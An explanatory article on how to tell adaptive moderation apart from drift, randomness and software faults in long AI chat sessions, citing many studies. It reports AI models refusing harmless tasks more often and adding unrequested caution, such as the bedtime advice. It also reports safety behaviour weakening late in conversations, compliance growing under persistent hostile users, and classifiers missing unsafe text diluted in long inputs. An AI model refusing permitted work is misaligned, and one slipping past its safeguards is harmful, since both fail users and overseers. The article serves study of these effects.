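# Telling adaptive moderation apart from ordinary drift in long AI conversations

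## How a chat service produces each reply, and what can change it

An AI chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a service built around a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, one piece at a time. Over a long session, the assistant's replies may become shorter, slower, more cautious or more forgetful. Sometimes this happens because a safeguard has reacted to something in the conversation, as the developer intended. In other cases the cause is the accumulated text of the conversation, a busy server, a measure to save money, or a bug. The effects of these different causes can look alike to the user.

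For example, a volunteer at a small museum is preparing an exhibition about a nineteenth-century granite quarry. An assistant has spent most of an afternoon helping her draft captions, writing in full, lively paragraphs. At turn 60 (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply), she asks how the quarrymen used black powder to split the stone. The reply is three lines long, includes a warning about explosives, and ends by asking when the exhibition opens, which she mentioned at turn 8. Although her project is harmless, she wonders whether a safeguard affected the reply.

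### The path of one message

The model retains nothing of the first 59 turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide to Claude's programming interface (API), describes the interface as stateless, meaning that by default the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. At turn 60, the service puts together a transcript of everything so far and adds the new message at the end. Developers can write earlier assistant turns in that transcript themselves, so those turns may not have come from Claude. The transcript also has to fit into the context window, the text a model can read when it writes a reply, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). When space runs short, some services replace older turns with a summary, a step known as compaction, which can easily leave out a date from turn 8.

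The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before the conversation history. Anthropic uses one in every chat in its own apps. For each current model, Anthropic's *System prompts* provides one version of the core text, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the versions for other chats. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes asking the model Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that does not appear in its published prompt. The model described further blocks of instructions for memory, web search, file creation and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits what Anthropic discloses about unpublished versions.

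The service can also add instructions, called inserted reminders, partway through a conversation, often without the user seeing them. With Claude, a developer appends a system message to the end of the history, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that this message overrides the original system prompt where the two conflict. Cost is a major reason for this design. Anthropic can reuse its processing of the earlier text only if that text matches byte for byte, so editing the system prompt would force the servers to process everything again, while adding a message at the end does not. Many inserted reminders are routine, such as a notice that the token budget is running low.

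Anthropic also sends its own reminders. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page containing the English system prompt for the model Claude Opus 5, lists six, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic may send one "when a classifier fires or another condition is met".

A classifier is an automated check, separate from the reply, that scores text for risk. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm is a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. When it flags one, a banner appears with sources of human help. Other classifiers may have less visible effects, such as triggering a reminder or a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers the flagged request.

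The chosen model then writes its reply on a server shared with many other users, and heavy load can slow it down. Further checks may screen the reply before it reaches the user. A developer who calls Claude through the API also receives the name of the model that answered, the reason it stopped, the number of tokens and, after a refusal, the category of policy behind it. The volunteer sees only the reply and whatever else the app's designers chose to display.

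### The reply as a random draw

The whole path fits into one line:

reply ~ P( · | model, instructions, history, insertions, server )

A chat service draws each reply at random from a probability distribution over all possible replies. That distribution depends on five things, and a change in any of them can alter the reply: the snapshot of the model (a fixed, dated version), the instructions in the system prompt, the history the user can see, any hidden insertions, and the state of the server, including settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

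Instructions alone make a measurable difference to a model's replies. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests more safely in the Claude app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. An instruction can also make replies worse unintentionally. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final replies under about 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

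The conversation history can change a reply in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who adds that the knife is for killing their sister. The model can also change during a session, because users of the Claude app can switch between models. The Opus 5 prompt states that earlier messages in a thread may come from a different model.

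Two replies can differ even if all five terms stay exactly the same. For every next token the model computes a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives it as

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting named temperature. The service picks one token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running to open the volunteer's reply: one that leads into a full answer, with a score of 2, and one that leads into a warning, with a score of 1. At T = 1 the warning wins 27% of the time. At T = 0.5 it wins 12% of the time. Since every token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, a different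 opening can send the whole reply down a different road.

At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the highest-scoring token, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Many commercial services still do not guarantee identical output at that setting. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) attributes this to rounding on graphics processors, which can vary slightly from run to run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from the randomness of the implementation, which remains after sampling is turned off.

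Whether a model refuses a request can depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times across four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random choices). Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. When only the seed varied, the figure was 13% to 24% at temperature 1. At temperature zero it was still 5% to 12%, though some of that came from inconsistent labelling.

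These were single requests, most of them plainly harmful, to models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the rates don't show how often a large assistant would refuse to write a museum caption. The differences between types of request are more useful. Replies to requests for copyrighted text, where the models' training apparently left the boundary unclear, were by far the least consistent. For 89% of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm produced that much variation. A request about black powder for a history exhibition is closer to the unclear kind.

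Longer sessions are also more likely to contain an odd reply by chance. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of being oddly cautious, a session of 60 turns would contain at least one such reply about 70% of the time. The volunteer's one strange caption is therefore poor evidence that anything has changed. Several in a row would be better evidence, although replies in a real conversation are not independent. The model reads earlier replies before writing the next, so one odd reply can make another more likely.

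### Adaptive moderation, drift and artifacts

If the distribution of replies really has changed, it helps to sort the causes by whether the developer intended the change and whether it depends on the content of the conversation.

| | Depends on what the conversation says | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Adaptive moderation; replies fitted to the type of question | Fixed safeguards; measures to save money or time |
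| **Unintended** | Drift that follows from the content | Drift that follows from length alone; load effects; software faults |

Adaptive moderation is a deliberate safeguard whose strictness depends on what has happened so far in the conversation or on the account. Willison found a small example in the system prompt of Claude Fable 5.1. Under that prompt, once Claude has declined to reproduce a song's lyrics, it must keep declining reworded requests for them until the conversation ends. The system prompt is the same at turn 60 as at turn 1, but what it requires of the model depends on the turns between. The underlying ban on lyrics is also a safeguard, but it isn't adaptive because it applies to every chat from the first message.

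Drift is an unintended change in a model's replies caused by the growing conversation itself. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones (THE Journal, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, 2025). This drift was towards less caution, the opposite of what the volunteer saw. Drift appears twice in the table because a conversation can affect the model through its content, for instance if the model matches the tone of its own earlier replies, or through its length alone.

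Many intended changes have nothing to do with safety. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for replies that the screen seemed frozen. Users soon complained that the assistant felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision a month later. Some intended changes depend on the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to give short replies to casual remarks and longer ones to detailed technical questions, so replies should get shorter when a session turns chatty.

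In another change that March, Anthropic set Claude Code to discard the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's pause. This was meant to make resuming cheaper and quicker, but a bug repeated the discarding on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Because the length of the pause triggered the fault, a long lunch could have made the volunteer's assistant forgetful if she had been using one of the affected products, without any safeguard being involved.

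An artifact is any change in behaviour not caused by a safeguard, including drift, load effects, cost-saving measures and software faults. Changes are classified by their mechanism, regardless of whether anyone wanted the result. If a safeguard reacts to a mention of black powder in a harmless caption, that is still adaptive moderation, even though the developer did not want it. It is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard flags.

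The three oddities in the volunteer's reply may also have different causes. The lower reasoning effort, the bug and the word limit affected different groups of Anthropic's users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. An outside user without access to the code would find such problems much harder to diagnose.

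### Safeguards with no separate filter

Intention is especially hard to infer when the safeguard sits inside the model. A classifier is a safeguard around the model, a distinct component that either fires or does not. But developers also train the model itself to become more careful as warning signs build up. OpenAI took a step in this direction with OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports on training ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and to de-escalate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) goes further. Here the company trained the model to connect signals that are scattered over a conversation, so that an ordinary-looking request can meet with more caution because of something the user wrote much earlier. (OpenAI also carries short safety notes from one conversation to another.)

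In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, which were designed to imitate dangerous situations, this work improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, OpenAI found the replies broadly comparable with and without the added safety notes. This kind of safeguard is therefore a less likely explanation for a terse museum caption, but an average over many ordinary chats cannot rule it out for a caption that happens to mention explosives.

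Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may be "more wary for the remainder of the interaction" after a user expresses an intent to harm someone, even if the user then claims to have been joking. The constitution also states that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse and can rely on independent ones. A change in behaviour may therefore come from the trained model, from a filter outside it, or from both.

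Written instructions make adaptive moderation even harder to tell apart from ordinary drift. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off", and that on weapons the model should judge the conversation's cumulative output instead of each turn by itself. The same prompt includes a general request to be brief and concise, which is about style. A three-line reply about black powder would fit either the instruction about risky conversations or the one about style, but it would be adaptive moderation only if the former caused it. Both instructions can take effect without a banner or a change of model.

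## How accumulated conversation changes a model's replies

Replies can change late in a session even if the snapshot, the system prompt and the server stay the same and no safeguard acts, because the conversation history has grown. At turn 60, the input to the museum volunteer's assistant contains 59 earlier exchanges before her question about black powder, and the assistant wrote much of that text.

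### More text, the same amount of attention

A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights, using the same kind of formula that it uses to choose words:

weight(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ is the score of earlier token j and the sum runs over all the text so far. The weights always add up to 1, so new text takes its share from old text. Suppose that the tokens of one instruction, such as "write full paragraphs", together count for as much as 1,000 ordinary tokens. After 1,000 tokens of conversation the instruction has half the weight. After 9,000 it has a tenth, and after 19,000 a twentieth. A real model runs this calculation many times in parallel, and some of those calculations may score instructions highly enough to resist the crowding, so the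 arithmetic shows a tendency and not a measured rate.

Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that a model departed from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that they suggested fading attention as one cause, and cites later experiments in which models followed instructions less as conversations grew. The 2024 model was LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026)), which differs greatly from a current assistant talking to a person. The evidence that models follow instructions less in longer conversations is stronger than the evidence that fading attention is the cause.

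Position in the conversation matters as well as length. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, had models update a summary over eight turns while a simulated user supplied new documents at each turn. In the last summary, 20% of the citations went to documents from turn 8, but only about 8% to those from turn 2 or turn 3. Documents from the first turn were also cited more than those from the middle turns. The volunteer mentioned her opening date at turn 8 of 60, where a model can easily overlook it, although stronger models showed less of this effect.

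### The same task, whole or in pieces

The summaries were one part of a larger experiment. Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing programs, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In one version, the model receives all of this in a single message. In another, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. A third version lists all the pieces in a single message, to check that the splitting itself did no damage.

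The team ran 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations. Spreading a task over several turns cut the average score by 39% compared with giving it whole. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their score on the whole task, so rewording explains little of the loss.

The transcripts suggest that models do worse partly because they answer too early. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored an average of 31 out of 100 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it did so in the last fifth. To answer early, a model has to invent facts that the user has not yet given. Those facts stay in the transcript, and the model builds on them along with the real ones. Answers also grew longer as the models patched earlier attempts. Even the correct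 programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message.

The models determined when they answered, so this comparison alone cannot prove that early answers caused the failures. In a test that gives stronger evidence, the simulated user followed the last piece with one final message restating every piece. GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, but the model scored 91 when given the same information in a fresh conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining 14-point gap probably reflects the earlier turns, including the wrong answers. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, later edited the assistant's side of recorded conversations and found that a model's own replies can help or harm its final answer.

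The drop can occur even in a short session. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it appeared as soon as a task was split across two messages, and splitting the task into as many as eight made little further difference. It also doesn't affect every kind of work. The same two models translated documents just as well in instalments as all at once, presumably because they could handle each sentence separately. Most museum captions are also separate jobs, so early guesses would be a better explanation if the volunteer had spent the afternoon revising one caption.

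### Aptitude and reliability

An average drop of 39% could mean that some tasks have become impossible, or that every task has become a gamble. Laban and colleagues separate the two with three measures. For N runs of one instruction, with scores S₁ to S_N between 0 and 100:

average = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude describes how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. The team averages each measure over all instructions. In their worked example, a model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and every run scores either 0 or 100:

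| Result | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task: nine instructions always succeed, one never does | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, lost aptitude: six always succeed, four never do | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, lost reliability: nine succeed in six or seven runs out of ten, one never does | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results looked more like the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

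At temperature zero, which removes the intended randomness, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to about 3 points when it received the whole task at once but stayed near 30 in conversation. A single different token in an early reply is enough to make two conversations diverge, because it changes what the model reads at every later turn. Two users could therefore send the same messages and get replies of very different quality, with no safeguard involved.

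The team used simulated users and tasks that a program could mostly score, and did not test creative writing. But the setup favored the models, because the user always supplied all the necessary information in the end and the models could make several attempts.

### Newer models and real questions

The loss is smaller in some newer models, but it remains. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Laban's instructions on five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. Spreading the task over several turns lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Scores for DeepSeek V3.2 and the small open model Qwen3-14B each fell by more than 0.2. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the design to factual questions that require several reasoning steps. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scores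 fell by 17% when the models worked from memory and by 11.7% when they could search documents using the whole conversation. Run-to-run unreliability rose by 47%.

Users also change their minds, which hurts a model's performance more than revealing the details gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a simulated user revised or replaced earlier requests, and accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% compared with a single message. On software tasks, GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed tool calls without finishing.

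Real conversations are harder to interpret because the later questions differ from the earlier ones. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected exchanges between patients and verified physicians from a Reddit forum. Five models answered the patients' questions from 238 conversations in order, each with its own earlier answers in the history. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the physician's and scored it 100, 50 or 0.

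| Model | 1st question | 2nd | 3rd | 4th to 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

Every model got worse up to the third question and then roughly levelled off. Errors also clustered. GPT-5 answered wrongly 39% of the time after a wrong answer, but only 6% after a correct one. At first sight, this resembles Laban's finding that models get lost and do not recover.

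Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with physicians' answers to test whether bad answers in the history had caused the decline. GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59 to 50, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the drop occurs because follow-up questions are harder. Difficult cases could also explain why errors cluster.

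Their test rules out bad earlier answers as the main cause, but it does not fully establish that harder questions are the cause instead. Every follow-up still came with some history, so the test cannot separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of reading any earlier exchange. The physicians also wrote far less than the models, averaging 62 words against GPT-5's 386, which left the models with less material to build on. A user who sees a run of weaker answers may be asking harder questions, and only an experiment that holds the task fixed, like Laban's, can separate that from the effect of the conversation history.

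### Persona drift

A model's character can change during a conversation, as well as the accuracy of its answers. Developers train the model to play a helpful assistant, and persona drift is a gradual move away from that role.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in 275 different roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and again as its ordinary self. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated

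v = average for the ordinary assistant − average over the other roles

position = h · v

where h is the list of activations for a new reply. The direction v is the assistant axis. A high position means that the model's internal state resembles its state as an ordinary assistant, and a low one means that it resembles the other roles. The axis also has a causal effect: when the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models were more willing to claim human lives and names.

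They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. The messages that moved them included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Ordinary captions should therefore cause little persona drift, though a caption in a character's voice, such as a homesick quarryman's, might cause more.

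Most of the movement called "drift" did not build up over time. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A conversation can still pull the model away over many turns, because each reply influences what the user writes next, but returning to practical questions should bring the model most of the way back.

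Moving away from the assistant end also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas the volunteer's assistant became more careful. (Refusals can shift with length in either direction, for other reasons.)

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the history of long programming sessions at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A fresh assistant tended to reply that it had no preferences, while one with a real session in its history might choose Python. To separate the effect of content from that of length, they also put the question to models that had read an equally long history of meaningless filler. After the real session, 17 of 23 models sounded less like the standard assistant by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift appeared at the earliest points measured, and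 compaction did not reliably undo it.

This contradicts Lu and colleagues less directly than it seems, because they measured the model's internal state while it helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues measured how it talked about itself afterwards. The second measure also depends on which AI judge scores it. Across 57 sessions, five judges disagreed on whether one model's average shift was towards or away from the assistant style, although they agreed more closely on which models shifted most. An extension in September 2026 found a large shift in Claude Opus 5, almost none in GPT-6, and an intermediate one in Claude Fable 5.1. Results from one assistant are therefore a poor guide to another, even one from the same company.

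### Drift that settles

If every turn added a little more drift, long sessions would eventually become useless. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that this does not happen. They compared small and mid-sized open models with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation and also received the original goal. At each turn t they computed Dₜ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next tokens. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it equals zero when they match. Their model of drift is

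Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where gₜ(Dₜ) is the systematic change from one turn to the next, ηₜ is random variation, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder of the original goal. Drift settles if g is positive when D is small and negative when D is large.

In an invented example, g = 6 − 0.5D. Without the random part, the distance D starts at zero, rises to 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 over the first four turns, and levels off at 12. A reminder that removes 2 points at every turn lowers that level to 8. A single reminder lowers the distance once, and then it climbs back towards 12.

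The researchers tested the idea in two settings. In one, the models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The distance from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average distance by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's rating of how well the models kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

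To estimate where drift settles, the team fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the changes in drift between turns, where D is the drift level. The line crosses zero at D* = −a/b, the level at which drift stops changing on average. With reminders, that level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope b as a restoring force that pulls the model back, but chance alone can also produce a negative slope. If the distance varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the previous turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be about −1. Without reminders, the slopes for the two LLaMA models were −1.05 and −1.43. With reminders, the slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −2.44, and in a linear model any slope below −2 makes deviations grow. The data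 are better evidence that drift levelled off over a short conversation than that a force held it there.

Much of the degradation evidence is compatible with a plateau, because a conversation can get worse quickly and then stay about equally bad. In Laban's smaller test, two messages were enough to cause the drop, and further splitting added little. The medical scores changed little after the third question, and the style shift in coding sessions came early and then declined slightly. Dongre's experiment also measured a test model's distance from GPT-4.1 rather than the quality of its answers. If both models go wrong in the same way, that distance stays flat while their answers get worse. GPT-4.1 was among Laban's 15 models and kept only 62% of its whole-task score in conversation, although the copy in Dongre's experiment had the advantage of seeing the original goal.

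The accounts conflict over recovery. A restoring force should bring a conversation back after a bad turn, but Laban and colleagues found that models tended not to recover from a wrong turn. Averages can hide this conflict, because a flat average may combine conversations that go well throughout with others that stay stuck. The evidence on reminders is more consistent. Restating the task recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss in Laban's test. In coding sessions, one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected format restored the assistant style in nearly every model, and the effect did not measurably fade during the period tested. Other short instructions worked about as well, so a reminder's recency may matter more than its content.

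### An early drop, a slow slide or a plateau

Each explanation implies a different course over the session:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Instructions lose their share of attention | Steep loss at first, then a slow slide |
| The model keeps an early wrong guess | A drop within the first few turns, with little recovery |
| Each revision risks breaking earlier work | A steady slide |
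| The subject moves the model's persona | Changes up or down with the topic |
| Drift settles at an equilibrium | An early rise in drift, then a plateau; a temporary improvement after a reminder |

The early drop also appears in a recent test of assistants that use software tools. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Like every other model tested, it lost the most at the first follow-up. It then regained about 3 points. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because the AI judge could not see tool results from earlier requests and may have marked down answers that relied on them.

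Programming shows the clearest gradual decline. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changing requirements. All six ended below their starting score, and in 40% to 73% of tasks the program lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. Later turns rarely restored it. Each request changes the same program, so there is more to break as the conversation goes on.

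Drift can also appear later in a conversation. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between a voice assistant and older adults. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. So even if drift levels off after eight or ten turns, it may increase again by turn 60.

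The change in the volunteer's session came in a single reply, so none of the gradual patterns fits it well. By turn 60, one more exchange barely changes an old instruction's share of attention, and an early wrong guess should have caused trouble sooner. The forgotten date could easily be drift. The sudden caution is more likely a response to her latest message, or chance. But that message was also the first to mention an explosive, so a safeguard that reacted to it would have changed the reply at the same turn.

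## Refusals and caution that shift with length alone

Users blame safeguards for refusals more readily than for any other change. If an assistant refuses more often as a session goes on, it seems natural to conclude that a safeguard has detected something. Researchers can test this by lengthening the input with text that contains nothing for a safeguard to detect.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did this with four AI agents, models that carry out a task by calling software tools one step at a time. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark whose public test set has harmless tasks and 44 harmful ones, in categories such as fraud and disinformation. The tools were simulated, so no agent posted or sent anything real. The team used the easiest wording of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that an agent would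 rarely fail just because the task was hard.

They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding: random tokens, unrelated fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages on the task's general subject, or a list of other tasks the agent was told to ignore. Only the random tokens and the fiction were clearly harmless. The list of tasks included harmful ones, and an article about propaganda might make a model more cautious, although the team tried to avoid that. The padding went either before the task, like earlier exchanges, or after it, like material a user adds to a request.

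With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens; lower again at 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by about 10 points |
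| GPT-5 | Very high throughout | Stable up to 10,000 tokens; not tested further |

GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 2 of 44 tasks to refusing about 17, though the tasks were the same and carried no added risk. The size of Grok 4 Fast's fall in refusals is less certain. The final rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but according to its results section the rate was half as high at 200,000 tokens, which would be about 40%. Grok's performance on harmful tasks also collapsed, so it mostly could not do the work it had stopped refusing.

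### Refusals without a safety reason

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Random tokens give a model no reason to think a task more dangerous, and GPT-4.1-nano lost half its performance on harmless tasks at the same length. A model that can barely find its instructions in a mass of random words might reply that it cannot help. The team used a language model as a judge to label refusals (for GPT-4.1-nano, the judge was GPT-4.1-nano itself), and it could easily count such a reply as one. The observed total may therefore combine three things:

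observed refusals = refusals for safety + confused replies counted as refusals + blocks by a provider's filter

The experiment measured only the total, and only the first term of that total reflects the model's own judgment of risk. The count also depends on the judge. GPT-5 often declined by suggesting a harmless alternative, and the usual judge missed these refusals. The team therefore used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for that model.

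The team could not rule out the third term because they reached the models through outside services, using OpenAI's API for GPT-4.1-nano and an intermediary, OpenRouter, for the others. Any company along the way can run its own safety checks, and a researcher who sees only the final reply may not know whether the model or a filter produced it.

A filter's behaviour can also change with length even if nobody designed it to adapt. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on short and long inputs and found that they missed far more unsafe text in the long ones, mainly because harmless text diluted it. A few classifiers also produced malformed output on long inputs, which the researchers counted as a false alarm when the text was safe. If a live service treated malformed output as a warning, this fault would look like extra caution to the user.

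In an ordinary chat, the history comes before the latest request, but the refusal figures above come from an experiment that placed padding after the request. Padding before the task hurt performance less in the two models the team compared. The museum volunteer's 60 turns, at a few hundred words each, come to perhaps 25,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to climb somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens. But her history consists of coherent captions and her request is harmless, so that threshold may not apply to her session.

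### Newer models and ordinary histories

These four models are now more than a year old, and the team left out Claude to save money. The figures are a poor guide to any current assistant, but later work also found refusal rates both rising and falling. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals of AgentHarm tasks after a single exchange with refusals over a multi-step job. Across eight models, the two rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Four models refused more in the longer test and four refused less. The two tests used different set-ups, so length may not explain the whole difference.

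Other recent results lean towards less caution. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and found that they behaved less safely on longer ones. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models became more compliant as a hostile user persisted, although accumulated text may not be the only reason.

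The content of a harmless conversation, as well as its length, can affect how readily an assistant answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) put the same final question to GPT-4o-mini at the end of conversations of one to nine turns, and measured how well the model declined to answer when it should. After unanswerable questions, it did this about as well as before, or slightly better. After answerable questions it did worse, apparently because it had settled into answering. An assistant that has just said "I don't know" several times may therefore be more likely to say it again, and a user could mistake this habit for a safeguard becoming stricter.

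### Safeguards that weaken

The best-known developer statement on this subject describes a loss of caution. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It said its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations and suggested that this was because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

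OpenAI had little to gain from admitting this, which makes the direction of the effect credible. But it did not say how often the problem occurs or at what length it begins. Nor did it separate the effect of length from that of content, and a person in crisis may write very differently after several hours. OpenAI also runs classifiers that block unsafe replies, and it acknowledged that these sometimes underestimate how severe the content is. When an unsafe answer reaches a user late in a conversation, both the model's training and the filter have failed.

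The weakness also varies between models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Anthropic ran a harder test, in which Claude models continued conversations begun by an older, less well-behaved version. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. A model can therefore respond appropriately even when earlier replies in the conversation were poor, and an observer cannot assume that a newer model shares its predecessor's weakness.

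### Claude's bedtime advice

Unwanted caution can take forms other than refusal. In spring 2026, hundreds of Claude users reported that the assistant kept telling them to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one of these messages: "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another user said Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning.

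Some users thought Anthropic had added a feature to protect their wellbeing. This was a reasonable guess, since OpenAI says ChatGPT encourages people to take a break during very long sessions. Such a feature would be adaptive moderation, because it reacts to the conversation's length. Others thought Anthropic wanted to save computing power by getting heavy users to leave. That would be an artifact, even if Anthropic intended it.

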